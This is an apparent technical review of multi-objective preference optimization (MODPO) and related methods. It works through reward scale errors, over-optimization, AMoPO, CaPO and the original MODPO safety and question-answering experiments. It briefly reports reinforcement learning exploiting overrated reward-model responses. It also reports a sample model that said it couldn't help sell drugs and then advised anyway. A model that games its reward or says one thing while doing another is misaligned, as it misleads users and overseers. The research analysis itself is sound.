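This is DPO's logit with a different reference model, a weighted geometric mean of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_a$. In the A/B/C example with equal weights, the new reference gives the three responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. DPO on the helpfulness labels, with this reference and a strength of 2, has its optimum at 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31, the same as before. The reference for the helpfulness run therefore contains all the changes the harmlessness run made to the probabilities, including its mistakes.

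Those mistakes are more likely on unfamiliar text. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compares the two kinds of reward model on data unlike their training data. Models trained on Reddit summaries judged summaries of news articles, and models trained on UltraFeedback judged new responses from two versions of Llama 3. The implicit reward did consistently worse than the explicit one in both tests. The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, so the gap may differ for larger models. Still, the result is a reason to prefer an explicit reward when the auxiliary data and the labelled pairs come from different sources.

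### Which dataset supplies the labels

A developer with preference pairs for both objectives has to choose which set to train on and which to turn into an auxiliary reward. Zhou and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of dataset order and reward type. Two used harmlessness as the auxiliary objective, one with an implicit reward and the other with an explicit reward. The third swapped the roles of the two datasets. All three performed about equally well, and no front dominated the others. This agrees with the derivation, in which the optimum is the same whichever objective supplies the preference labels for training.

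However, the conditions of this test made a tie likely. Both sets of labels covered the same 10,000 or so response pairs from BeaverTails, so the auxiliary model scored the kind of text it was trained on. Pretrained reward models stood in for annotators in both sets. Real datasets are often less well matched in size and content.

The format of the feedback sometimes determines which objective supplies the labels and which goes in the margin. The labelled objective needs preference pairs, so ratings and rules fit more naturally in the margin. A developer could turn ratings into labels by comparing the scores of two responses, but this discards the size of each difference and leaves ties without a label.

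Dataset size matters because the language model trains only on responses in the labelled dataset. Suppose there are 100,000 pairs for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. Training on the helpfulness labels covers many more prompts, but a harmlessness reward model trained on only 2,000 pairs must then score up to 200,000 responses. Swapping the roles gives a better auxiliary reward but leaves the language model only 2,000 pairs, which it could memorize quickly. The larger dataset seems the better source of labels if the smaller one is enough to train a decent reward model. The datasets may also differ in how often they include each kind of comparison. Gopalan and colleagues showed that these frequencies can change DPO's result when the network can't represent the optimum, even with perfect labels.

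Label noise shrinks the estimated reward differences whether a dataset trains the auxiliary reward model or supplies the preference labels. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and random errors reverse 20% of the labels, A wins only 64% of comparisons, and its estimated reward advantage falls from 1 to 0.57. If the noisy data train the auxiliary reward model, the developer can test that model on a small clean sample and correct it before training the language model. If the noisy data supply the preference labels, the noise goes directly into the language model's loss. This favours using the noisier dataset for the margin, at least when a clean sample exists. These arguments follow from the form of the loss, and the ablation doesn't test them.

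### Scores only for responses in the dataset

Because MORLHF keeps sampling and scoring new responses, it can find ones that the reward model overrates. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses is of a kind that the reward model overrates by 10 points. With a weight of 0.5 on that reward and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum multiplies the odds of such responses by about 22,000, so they make up 96% of the model's output.

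MODPO has the same optimum in theory, but it uses scores only for the responses in its dataset. If the reward model overrates few of them, the policy has little chance to learn the error. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) makes a similar point about DPO, which avoids this kind of over-optimization because it never uses a reward model to evaluate responses found by exploration. In the paper's experiments, PPO over-optimized severely and DPO outperformed it. MODPO is more exposed to reward errors than DPO, because mistakes that are common in the dataset still enter the margin.

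The disadvantage is that the loss doesn't directly control responses outside the dataset. Suppose two responses each start with a probability of 0.01. Training could raise the preferred one to 0.1 and leave the other at 0.01, or it could lower them to 0.001 and 0.0001. In both cases $h$ is 2.3, so the loss is the same, but in the second case almost all of their original probability has moved to responses outside the dataset.

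*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that after DPO training on Anthropic's dialogue data, the probabilities that Pythia-410M, a small language model, assigned to preferred and dispreferred responses could both fall while the gap between them improved. It also reports that probability concentrated on outputs in which the model was already confident.

### Over-optimization in DPO-type training

DPO-type methods commonly improve at first and then get worse as the model moves further from its reference, according to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, cite evidence that methods with a fixed dataset deteriorate more than those that sample new responses. They attribute the gap to how DPO penalizes divergence. Near the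 reference model, the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2h^2}{8}$$

The linear term pushes the two responses apart, and the squared term limits how far. If the pairs came from the current model, the squared term's gradient would match that of a KL penalty, up to a constant. With pairs from the reference model, the two gradients diverge as training proceeds. The squared term then tends to lower the probability of both responses in the dataset and raise that of unlabelled responses. In an example with four possible responses, the two gradients pointed in increasingly different directions as $\beta$ fell, and at small values they could oppose each other.

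The same expansion for MODPO shows that the restraint also depends on the margin $m$. The coefficient $1/8$ becomes $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)/2$, and $\beta/w_k$ replaces $\beta$. At $m = \pm 3$, the coefficient is less than a fifth of its value at $m = 0$, so pairs with large margins contribute little restraint near the reference model.

Nguyen and colleagues propose multiplying the loss on each pair by an importance weight, which is larger when the current model is more likely than the reference model to produce both responses. They cap the weight to prevent extreme values and report less over-optimization than with other remedies. A developer could multiply MODPO's loss by the same weight, but reweighting can't add responses that the dataset lacks.

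*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem through data coverage. DPO's theoretical guarantees require data that cover every model it might choose. Without such data, DPO can choose a model much worse than another that the data cover well. The paper's alternative trains several small adapters on separate parts of the dataset and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability. It consistently improved on DPO in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and also did well at 34 billion. Using it with MODPO would require a separate set of adapters for every setting of the objective weights.

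These studies don't test MODPO, but its loss has the features they identify as causes, since it uses a fixed set of responses and has no explicit KL penalty. Barla and colleagues also warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop training, because it is only a loose proxy for response quality. This is another reason to choose the stopping point by scoring new responses. The auxiliary reward models can score them for their own objectives, and explicit reward models are probably better suited to this because implicit ones perform worse on unfamiliar text. The labelled objective has no reward model, so checking it requires a separate judge.

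### AMoPO and the case against reward models

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) object in *AMoPO* that methods such as MODPO depend on several models, which makes them slow and compute-intensive. Their alternative, adaptive multi-objective preference optimization, uses only the model being trained. It uses SimPO's reward, which averages the log-probability of a response over its tokens.

To separate the objectives, they write a different prompt for each one. It names a quality such as correctness, explains the rating scale and includes the response's score. With $x_j$ as the prompt for objective $j$, the loss is

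$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \alpha_j\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_j) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_j)\Big)\Big]$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ depend on how confident the model is under each prompt. For each prompt, AMoPO computes the mean and variance of the token probabilities and draws a number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It then converts the draws into weights with a softmax. Since the means lie between 0 and 1, weights based on the means alone would differ by at most a factor of about 2.7. A developer can also use fixed weights.

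AMoPO removes the reward models but still needs scores. Liu and colleagues used human ratings of helpfulness and correctness from HelpSteer2 and had GPT-4o rate how well each response followed instructions. The loss treats the same response as preferred under every objective, so conflicts between objectives affect training only through the scores in the prompts.

They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table reports win rates against GPT-4 for the first two benchmarks and an average rating out of 10 for MT-Bench.

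| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MODPO | 52.8% | 63.4% | 8.57 |
| 7B | SimPO | 56.1% | 64.2% | 8.50 |
| 7B | AMoPO | 58.5% | 64.4% | 8.63 |
| 7B | AMoPO without length normalization | 40.5% | 62.0% | 8.27 |
| 14B | MODPO | 55.7% | 68.8% | 8.72 |
| 14B | SimPO | 58.6% | 67.8% | 8.90 |
| 14B | AMoPO | 63.9% | 73.4% | 9.0 |
| 14B | AMoPO without length normalization | 50.3% | 72.0% | 8.7 |

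The paper's headline improvement of 28.5% is an average over seven baselines and both model sizes. Most of it comes from one very weak baseline, ORPO, without which the average is about 9.5%. The improvement over MODPO is 4.4% for the smaller model and 8.2% for the larger one.

Length normalization may explain much of AMoPO's lead over MODPO, so these results don't show that removing reward models helps. Without length normalization, the smaller AMoPO model scored below MODPO on all three benchmarks. SimPO, which also normalizes by length but has only one objective, beat MODPO on AlpacaEval 2 at both model sizes. Comparing AMoPO with a length-normalized MODPO would be fairer.

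Liu and colleagues also ran MODPO at only one weight, 0.5, so they didn't compare the range of trade-offs each method can produce. The difference was smaller in their human evaluation. On 60 prompts, five evaluators gave the larger AMoPO model average scores of 3.49 for helpfulness and 3.22 for correctness, compared with 3.41 and 3.20 for MODPO.

### One reward model for every weight

MODPO reuses its auxiliary reward models across weight settings, so the extra training they require is a weaker objection than it looks. The MODPO baseline in the AMoPO experiments didn't require training one, because Liu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model that already scored the qualities they wanted.

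Zhou and colleagues explicitly say that a developer can train MODPO's reward models once for all the weights. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly says that MODPO requires "training separate reward models for different weight configurations". It also lists MODPO as a method that doesn't let users specify weights, although the weights are an input to MODPO's loss.

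The confusion may come from Zhou and colleagues' statement that MODPO trains a "collective reward model" for each setting of the weights. This model is the language model itself, which defines the reward implicitly, not an additional network.

In their safety experiment, the auxiliary reward needs no extra training run. The experiment trains six models, with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The model at weight 0 is trained with DPO on harmlessness labels, and it also supplies the auxiliary reward for the four models at weights 0.2 to 0.8. The model at weight 1 needs no auxiliary reward. An explicit reward model would add a seventh run, though that run would take less compute if the reward model were small.

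The number of auxiliary models grows with the number of objectives, not with the number of weight settings. Most of the compute goes into training a language model for each setting, which AMoPO with fixed weights also requires. Because the auxiliary reward is reused across settings, an error in it affects every model on the front except the one trained only on the labelled objective.

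## Scale and errors in the auxiliary reward

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still lead MODPO to the wrong policy, because the optimum depends on how large the reward differences are. A weight of 0.5 on each objective gives them equal influence only if both rewards are in the same unit. In the derivation, that unit is the log-odds of a preference, so a difference of 1 in harmlessness reward should mean that annotators who judge only harmlessness prefer the safer response 73% of the time.

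The loss does not enforce the correct scale for an auxiliary reward, because some model fits the labels whatever function is in the margin. A wrong scale still changes the optimum, which follows from substituting the erroneous reward into $\beta h = w_k\Delta r_k + w_{-k}\cdot\Delta r_{-k}$.

### Rewards that are too large or too small

Suppose there is one auxiliary objective, with weight $w_a = 1 - w_k$, and its reward model multiplies every true difference by $c$. The optimum becomes

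$$\beta h = w_k\,\Delta r_k + c\,w_a\,\Delta r_a$$

The coefficients now add up to $S = w_k + c\,w_a$ instead of one. Dividing both sides by $S$ gives

$$\frac{\beta}{S}\,h = \frac{w_k}{S}\,\Delta r_k + \frac{c\,w_a}{S}\,\Delta r_a$$

which is the correct optimum for different weights and a different $\beta$. With equal weights, $c = 4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the sum $S$ is 2.5. The effective weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the effective $\beta$ is 0.04. The model therefore favours the auxiliary objective and also moves further from the reference model than the developer intended.

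At $c = 4$ and a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1, a set of evenly spaced weights works out as follows:

| Nominal auxiliary weight | Effective auxiliary weight | Effective $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.029 |

Most of the models cluster near the auxiliary end of the front. The falling $\beta$ might also make a front with a scale error look better than a correct one unless the comparison includes KL divergence.

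A developer who knows $c$ can fully correct a scale error, because the loss depends on $\beta$, the weights and $c$ only through the ratios $\beta/w_k$ and $c\,w_a/w_k$. With $c = 4$, setting $w_k = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$ gives the same loss on every pair as a correct reward with equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$. Changing only the weights would restore the balance between the two rewards but leave the effective $\beta$ at 0.063 instead of 0.1.

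Evidence on how much scale matters in practice comes from reinforcement learning. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a voting score between 0 and 1 with a self-certainty score whose range depends on the model's vocabulary size. Without separate normalization, self-certainty dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy on downstream tasks fell. *APEX* (2026) warns of a similar problem in image generation, where rewards with a larger spread can influence training disproportionately. In both papers, the problem arises when training sums the rewards before normalizing, which removes the sum's overall scale but leaves the imbalance between the rewards. MODPO doesn't normalize even the sum, so a scale error also gives it the wrong $\beta$.

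### Errors in individual comparisons

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels, so only errors that differ between the two responses in a pair affect the loss.

An error of $\varepsilon$ in one pair's auxiliary difference shifts the optimal $h$ by $w_a\varepsilon/\beta$. With $w_a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 1 shifts it by 5, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 148. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same error multiplies them by 2.7. Collecting more labels for the pair doesn't remove this shift, because the labels only make the estimate of the logit $z$ more precise, and the error is in the margin.

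This assumes that the network can fit each pair separately. If it treats similar pairs alike, random errors partly average out, though not completely. Suppose many prompts each have one response like A and one like B from the earlier example, and the network gives all of them the same $h$. Each harmlessness difference is wrong by +3 or −3 with equal probability, so the errors average to zero. With equal weights and $\beta = 1$, training settles at $h = -0.07$ instead of $-1$. The loss then predicts a 46% preference for A on half the pairs and nearly 100% on the other half, which averages to the observed 73%. This is equivalent to A's lead in helpfulness being 2.9 instead of 1. Smaller errors change $h$ much less. With errors of ±1, it settles at $-0.88$.

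Random errors in the auxiliary reward can increase the influence of the labelled objective, and so can an auxiliary reward that partly measures the labelled quality. For example, if helpfulness is the labelled objective and the harmlessness model adds half a point for every point of helpfulness, equal weights of 0.5 produce coefficients of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, a ratio of 60 to 40.

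**Distorted scores.** A reward model can also keep the order of responses but stretch or compress the distances between them. Suppose the harmlessness model outputs the sigmoid of its score, a number between 0 and 1. A's harmlessness changes from −2 to 0.12, and B's and C's from 1 to 0.73, so the gap between A and B shrinks from 3 to 0.61. At equal weights and $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31 to 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22, which makes A, the harmful answer, the most likely.

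Multiplying the rewards by a single scale factor can't correct the distortion from a sigmoid, because the sigmoid shrinks some gaps more than others. It multiplies small differences by 0.25 near a score of 0, but by only 0.018 near a score of 4 or −4. The auxiliary objective therefore keeps a quarter of its intended influence between two borderline answers and almost none between a very harmful answer and a slightly worse one. A developer who knows that a sigmoid was applied can undo it by taking the log-odds of the output. An unknown distortion is harder to find, because developers usually test a reward model by how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly, and applying any increasing function to the scores, including multiplication by a positive factor, leaves that accuracy unchanged.

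A reversed sign does show up in ranking accuracy, which falls below 50%. This mistake is easy to make with a model that measures harm. The public harm model that Zhou and colleagues used gives higher scores to worse answers, so they negated its scores. With the sign reversed, the optimum in the A/B/C example would give A a probability of 0.82.

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* trained Llama 2 7B on human ratings from HelpSteer, with helpfulness as the labelled objective and verbosity in the margin, and deliberately reversed the margin's sign to compare both directions. With the margin reversed, the model favoured concise answers at low helpfulness weights and helpful answers at high ones. Each setting had only one run, but the pattern matches the algebraic prediction.

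### The scale of the labelled objective

The labelled objective needs no explicit scores, but it still has a scale, which depends on how consistently annotators choose. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a Bradley-Terry model with an added noise scale $q$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\Big)$$

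Doubling both the rewards and the annotator noise $q$ leaves every preference probability unchanged, so preference labels determine only $\Delta r_k/q$, the reward difference in units of that noise. This ratio enters MODPO's optimum. If the annotators became twice as noisy, the labelled objective would lose half its influence, and nominally equal weights would become one third for the labelled objective and two thirds for the other.

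Random mistakes in the labels have a similar but less even effect. Suppose 10% of labels name the wrong response:

| True preference | True log-odds | Preference in the labels | Log-odds in the labels | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 | 80% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 68% | 0.78 | 78% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 1.52 | 69% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89% | 2.11 | 46% |

If 10% of the preference labels are wrong, nominally equal weights become about 0.41 for the labelled objective and 0.59 for the auxiliary one when the true preference is 90%. Strong preferences shrink most, because no response can win more than 90% of the labelled comparisons on average. If the auxiliary reward model learned from labels with the same error rate, the balance would stay roughly right, and the main effect would be a larger effective $\beta$.

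Equal weights don't mean equal importance, even when every reward is measured in log-odds. Annotators might agree almost perfectly on which of two answers is shorter but often disagree on which is kinder. The log-odds differences are then larger for brevity than for kindness, so brevity gets more influence at equal weights, though nobody decided that it matters more. Using log-odds makes the weights reproducible, but the developer still has to judge whether the resulting trade-off is good.

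Noise probably also varies between prompts, since unclear requests leave more room for disagreement. If the developer knew $q(x)$, they could restore the intended weights on every prompt by dividing by $w_k\,q(x)$ instead of $w_k$ in MODPO's logit. One of the losses that Khorasani and colleagues train has this form, although its margin reflects the strength of annotators' preferences rather than a second objective.

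However, the developer can't estimate $q(x)$ from MODPO's own data. Khorasani and colleagues prove that comparisons on a prompt can determine its noise scale only if the known margins can't be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each response. MODPO's margin is always such a difference, because it is one response's auxiliary score minus the other's. Larger rewards with more noise therefore fit the comparisons just as well, however many there are, so the developer has to get the scale from another source.

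At the other extreme, labels that come from comparing ratings, as in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, contain no noise. The log-odds are infinite for every pair, so the labelled objective has no finite scale. As with single-label pairs, the balance between objectives depends on when training stops and on how much the network shares between pairs, so a weight of 0.5 has no fixed meaning.

A developer who has calibrated scores can restore the scale by sampling preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model. For a score difference of 1, the higher-scoring response would be labeled as preferred 73% of the time. Training directly on the probability has the same optimum without the sampling noise. Raw ratings need to be converted to log-odds first, because one point on a five-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular difference in log-odds.

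### Standardizing the scores

The simplest remedy is to give every reward the same spread. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) scales all rewards linearly to roughly the range from 0 to 1. Its method samples two new responses and labels the one with the higher weighted score as preferred, so the scaling can determine which response is preferred.

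*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) standardizes its reinforcement learning rewards using the mean and variance of rewards on the supervised fine-tuned model's outputs. It keeps both values fixed because they would fluctuate sharply early in training if they were recomputed. MODPO doesn't have this problem because its responses never change, so the developer can compute the spread once. Subtracting the mean from both rewards doesn't change the margin, so only dividing by the spread matters.

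The spread of a reward's scores is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one response to another. If nearly all the responses in a dataset are safe, their harmlessness scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Dividing by it makes trivial differences ten times larger, so the optimal policy becomes less helpful in exchange for tiny gains in harmlessness. Dividing by the range instead can let a single extreme response shrink all the other differences.

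Normalizing separately for each prompt is worse in this setting. *Two is better than one* normalizes within groups of answers to the same prompt, which can be used to estimate how much answers vary. A MODPO dataset may have only two responses per prompt, and dividing their difference by their own standard deviation always gives the same magnitude, so only the sign of the difference is preserved.

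Standardizing also can't be applied to the labelled objective, which has no scores. A developer who scales the auxiliary reward to a standard deviation of 1 still doesn't know how that compares with the strength of the preferences in the labels.

### Fitting a temperature

Held-out preference pairs for the auxiliary objective give a better answer. The developer divides the reward model's differences by a temperature $T$ and chooses the value that minimizes

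$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{r_a(x,y_w) - r_a(x,y_l)}{T}\Big)$$

on average over those pairs. If the model reports a difference of 4 where annotators prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, the best temperature is 4. Estimating one number takes little data. With 500 pairs like these, the standard error of $1/T$ would be about 10%.

The pairs must be held out because a reward model can be far too confident about the labels it was trained on. Khorasani and colleagues guarded against this when fitting their prompt scale, which they compare to a temperature, by splitting the prompts into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four. They then trained a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt, with the scale limited to between one half and two.

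With Llama 3.1 8B, the full method had win rates of 68.0% and 65.3% against DPO on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as judge. The method also normalized by length and used margins for preference strength, so these win rates don't show how much the scale contributed.

A temperature corrects only the average scale of the auxiliary reward. It can't fix a distorted curve or a wrong score on a particular response, and a value fitted on one kind of text may not suit another. Rules and ratings don't come with preference pairs, so someone would have to collect pairs to fit the temperature. The fitted value also depends on how noisy the auxiliary annotators' labels are, and those annotators may have been more or less careful than the ones who labelled the training pairs. Still, fitting a temperature takes little compute and directly estimates the factor $c$ that the weights depend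 on.

### Replacing scores with win rates

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replace each score by an estimated win rate. Their method, CaPO, trains text-to-image models. It generates $N = 16$ images per prompt from the original model and gives image $i$ the calibrated reward

$$R_{\text{ca}}(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(y_i) - r(y_j)\big)$$

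CaPO converts each reward for an image into an estimate of how often that image would beat another one from the same model. Every reward then lies between 0 and 1, and CaPO averages them with equal weights. Training uses squared error to match the difference in implicit reward between two images to the difference in their average rewards.

The experiments used three reward models: MPS for overall human preference, VQAscore for how well the image matches the text, and VILA for aesthetics. For its training pairs, CaPO took preferred images from the best Pareto frontier and dispreferred images from the worst. A simpler version paired the images with the highest and lowest sums of calibrated rewards. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with win rates against the original model, whose average VILA score was 5.793.

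| Loss | Pair selection | MPS win rate | VQAscore win rate | Average VILA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum of rewards | 55.3% | 52.8% | 5.832 |
| CaPO | Sum of rewards | 57.8% | 54.3% | 5.833 |
| DPO | Pareto frontiers | 56.7% | 53.2% | 5.922 |
| CaPO | Pareto frontiers | 59.0% | 55.7% | 5.943 |

On GenEval, a benchmark of whether images contain the requested objects, CaPO raised the overall score from 0.68 to 0.71 for this model and from 0.55 to 0.59 for the older Stable Diffusion XL. Human raters preferred images from the CaPO-trained models to those from the original models 53.5% and 54.5% of the time, respectively, and to those from an existing DPO-trained version of Stable Diffusion XL 52.0% of the time. With five raters on each of 200 prompts, the standard error is at least 1.6 percentage points, so the 52.0% result could easily be chance.

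CaPO's gains over DPO are consistent but small, and they don't isolate the effect of calibration. The DPO runs in the table also used pairs chosen by calibrated rewards, so the comparison is between the two losses. Running CaPO with raw or merely standardized rewards would have measured the effect of calibration.

Win rates also depend on the scale of the raw rewards, because the formula passes their differences through a sigmoid. In the A/B/C example, with the three responses as the samples, the harmlessness gap between B and A is 0.68. If the raw scores were four times too large, the gap would be 0.75, a small error. If they were four times too small, it would fall to 0.27. The method is therefore much less sensitive to exaggerated rewards than to understated ones. For VQAscore, which isn't a Bradley-Terry reward, Lee and colleagues used a separate formula with a temperature set by hand.

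MODPO can't simply use these win rates in its margin, because its labelled objective would still be in log-odds. With equal weights and $\beta = 1$, the A/B pair would have an optimum of $h = 0.5 - 0.34 = 0.16$, which favours the harmful answer. Using random labels and putting the win rates of all objectives in the margin would give the objectives a common unit, but each would then need a reward model.

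### Choosing weights by their results

A developer can also ignore units, train models at several weights, and keep the one with the best-balanced answers. This works well against a pure scale error, which only moves models along the front and changes their $\beta$. The search has to cover both $\beta$ and the weights, with a training run for each combination. With $c = 4$, a developer who tried only auxiliary weights of 0.5 and above would get no model with an effective auxiliary weight below 0.8.

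Evaluation requires a judge that doesn't share the auxiliary reward's mistakes. If the same reward model supplies the margin and scores the results, it will overrate the same responses in training and evaluation.

Results from reinforcement learning suggest that weights alone may not balance the objectives. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately before weighting it, but reports that a model often still concentrates on a much easier objective, whatever the weights are. It therefore makes the easier reward conditional on the harder one. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to objectives with more influence on the gradient. If an objective has that influence only because its scores are too large, this rule might make the scaling error worse.

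### An experiment with corrupted margins

A brief search found no experiment that rescales or corrupts MODPO's auxiliary reward while holding everything else fixed. Zhou and colleagues varied the type of reward model and the roles of the datasets, but not the scale or accuracy of the scores. The closest test to this is the reversed verbosity margin. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* also retrained only the auxiliary reward model, separately on pairs where the objectives agreed and pairs where they conflicted. The paper treats the results as descriptive because those subsets differed in size and composition.

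Rescaling the auxiliary reward by a known factor $c$ hardly needs testing, because it is equivalent to changing the weights and $\beta$. For example, training with $c = 4$, equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$ uses exactly the same loss as training with a correct reward, a weight of 0.2 on the labelled objective and $\beta = 0.04$. Other errors can't be reproduced by any change of weights, and their effect on a real network is still an open question.

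The synthetic safety experiment by Zhou and colleagues would be a good starting point, because pretrained reward models stand in for the annotators and the true rewards are available. Drawing ten helpfulness labels per pair from the Bradley-Terry model would give helpfulness a finite scale. The true harmlessness reward would supply the margin, first unchanged and then with random errors of typical size 1 or 3 added to the reward differences. Separate runs would reverse 10% or 20% of the helpfulness labels. Each condition would need several objective weights and random seeds, with both true rewards and the KL divergence measured on new responses.

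The most informative measurement would be a regression of each training pair's $h$ on the error added to its margin. A slope near $w_a/\beta$ would mean that the network had memorized individual errors, while a slope near zero would mean that it had averaged them over similar pairs. In the second case, the models should lean towards helpfulness, as in the example with errors of ±3. Repeating the runs with a temperature fitted on 500 clean pairs would show how much of the intended balance this restores.

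## Experiments comparing MODPO with other methods

The main evidence for MODPO still comes from the paper that introduced it in 2023. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on safety with Alpaca-7B and on long-form question answering with LLaMA-7B. All training used LoRA, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added parameters.

### The baselines and their targets

The main baseline was MORLHF, trained with PPO. Another was best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest weighted reward. Best-of-$n$ needs no further training of the language model, but generating each answer takes $n$ times as much compute.

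The safety experiment had two more baselines, because both of its objectives had preference pairs. DPO soups trains one model per objective with DPO and then averages the models' parameters. DPO loss weighting trains a single model on both datasets, using a weighted sum of the two DPO losses.

In theory, DPO soups aims at nearly the same model as MODPO. A model trained to its optimum on objective $i$ alone has $\beta h_i = \Delta r_i$, so a weighted average of the log-ratio differences gives

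$$\beta\sum_i w_i h_i = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta r_i$$

MODPO's optimum corresponds to a weighted average of the log-ratios of models trained on each objective separately. DPO soups averages the models' parameters instead, which is equivalent only if the log-ratios change linearly with the parameters. This approximation is reasonable close to the reference model and gets worse further away. Where it holds, two training runs, one per objective, are enough to produce the whole Pareto front.

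Loss weighting has a different target. Suppose both objectives have labels for the same pair, with preference probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The weighted loss on that pair is lowest when

$$\sigma(\beta h) = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2$$

so it averages probabilities where MODPO adds log-odds. For A against B in the worked example, the average of 73% and 5% is 39%, which means $\beta h = -0.45$ instead of $-1$. If A trailed B by 10 on harmlessness instead of 3, loss weighting would only move to $-0.55$, while MODPO would move to $-4.5$. Loss weighting therefore can't treat an extremely harmful answer as much worse than a fairly harmful one.

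### Safety

The safety experiment used a 10,000-pair subset of BeaverTails, whose prompts are meant to provoke harmful answers. Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weights and two values of $\beta$, 0.1 and 0.5. In the first version, two public reward models relabelled every pair for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the same two models later scored the trained models' answers. This is a clean test of whether each method recovers the rewards used to produce its labels, but it doesn't measure whether people would like the answers.

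At both values of $\beta$, MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement learning because a model can get a high score just by refusing. This seems plausible, since PPO can find and reinforce refusals no matter how rare they are in the dataset.

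At $\beta = 0.1$, the two methods reached a given reward at about the same KL divergence. At $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO's lead was larger, but its models had also moved somewhat further from the reference model, which may account for some of the lead.

MODPO also beat DPO soups and loss weighting throughout. Zhou and colleagues think loss weighting may do worse because it learns from two noisy sets of preferences at once. Its compressed targets are another possible reason. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare KL divergence for these two baselines. Smaller targets would tend to keep a model closer to its reference, so some of MODPO's advantage over loss weighting may come from moving further from the reference.

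For best-of-$n$, $n$ was chosen so that the divergence, calculated as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, would match MODPO's average. At $\beta = 0.5$ this gave $n = 64$, a divergence of about 3.2. At $\beta = 0.1$ the required $n$ was impractically large, because it grows exponentially with the divergence (a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 samples). The experiments used 128 samples instead, which gave this baseline a divergence of about 3.9, lower than MODPO's.

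The second version of the experiment used the real human labels and compared MODPO with MORLHF only, at $\beta = 0.1$. GPT models judged each answer against one from the reference model. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but its content policy prevented it from judging the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests, so text-davinci-003, an older GPT-3.5 model, did that. MODPO again had the better front. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

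MORLHF also used linear reward models for both objectives, while MODPO used an implicit reward for harmlessness and the labels themselves for helpfulness. A linear layer is less flexible than a full language model, so MORLHF may have had worse rewards to maximize. MODPO did about as well in the ablation with a linear harmlessness model, which reduces this concern, but no experiment tested MORLHF with more flexible reward models. Their effect is most uncertain for helpfulness, where MODPO had its advantage.

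The sample answers show both good and bad compromises. When asked for the home address of the Secretary of State, the model trained only on helpfulness gave what it presented as a private address, the model with a helpfulness weight of 0.4 gave an office address, and the one at 0.1 refused. But when asked how to sell drugs, the 0.4 model said that it couldn't help and then gave advice anyway. Such a response can earn some reward on both objectives, so a sensible weighted sum doesn't guarantee a good answer. A few chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

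### Long-form question answering

In the second task, a model answers questions using passages from Wikipedia. The QA-Feedback dataset contains human preferences between answers and separate marks for particular kinds of error. Zhou and colleagues used overall preference as the labelled objective and based the margin on relevance, factuality or completeness, giving three pairs of objectives. They trained models at preference weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with $\beta = 0.5$.

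MODPO beat MORLHF on all three pairs at similar KL divergence. The gap was largest for relevance and factuality. These two rewards are discrete while the preference reward is continuous, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the combination made MORLHF's gradients noisier. The gap was smaller for completeness, whose reward is continuous.

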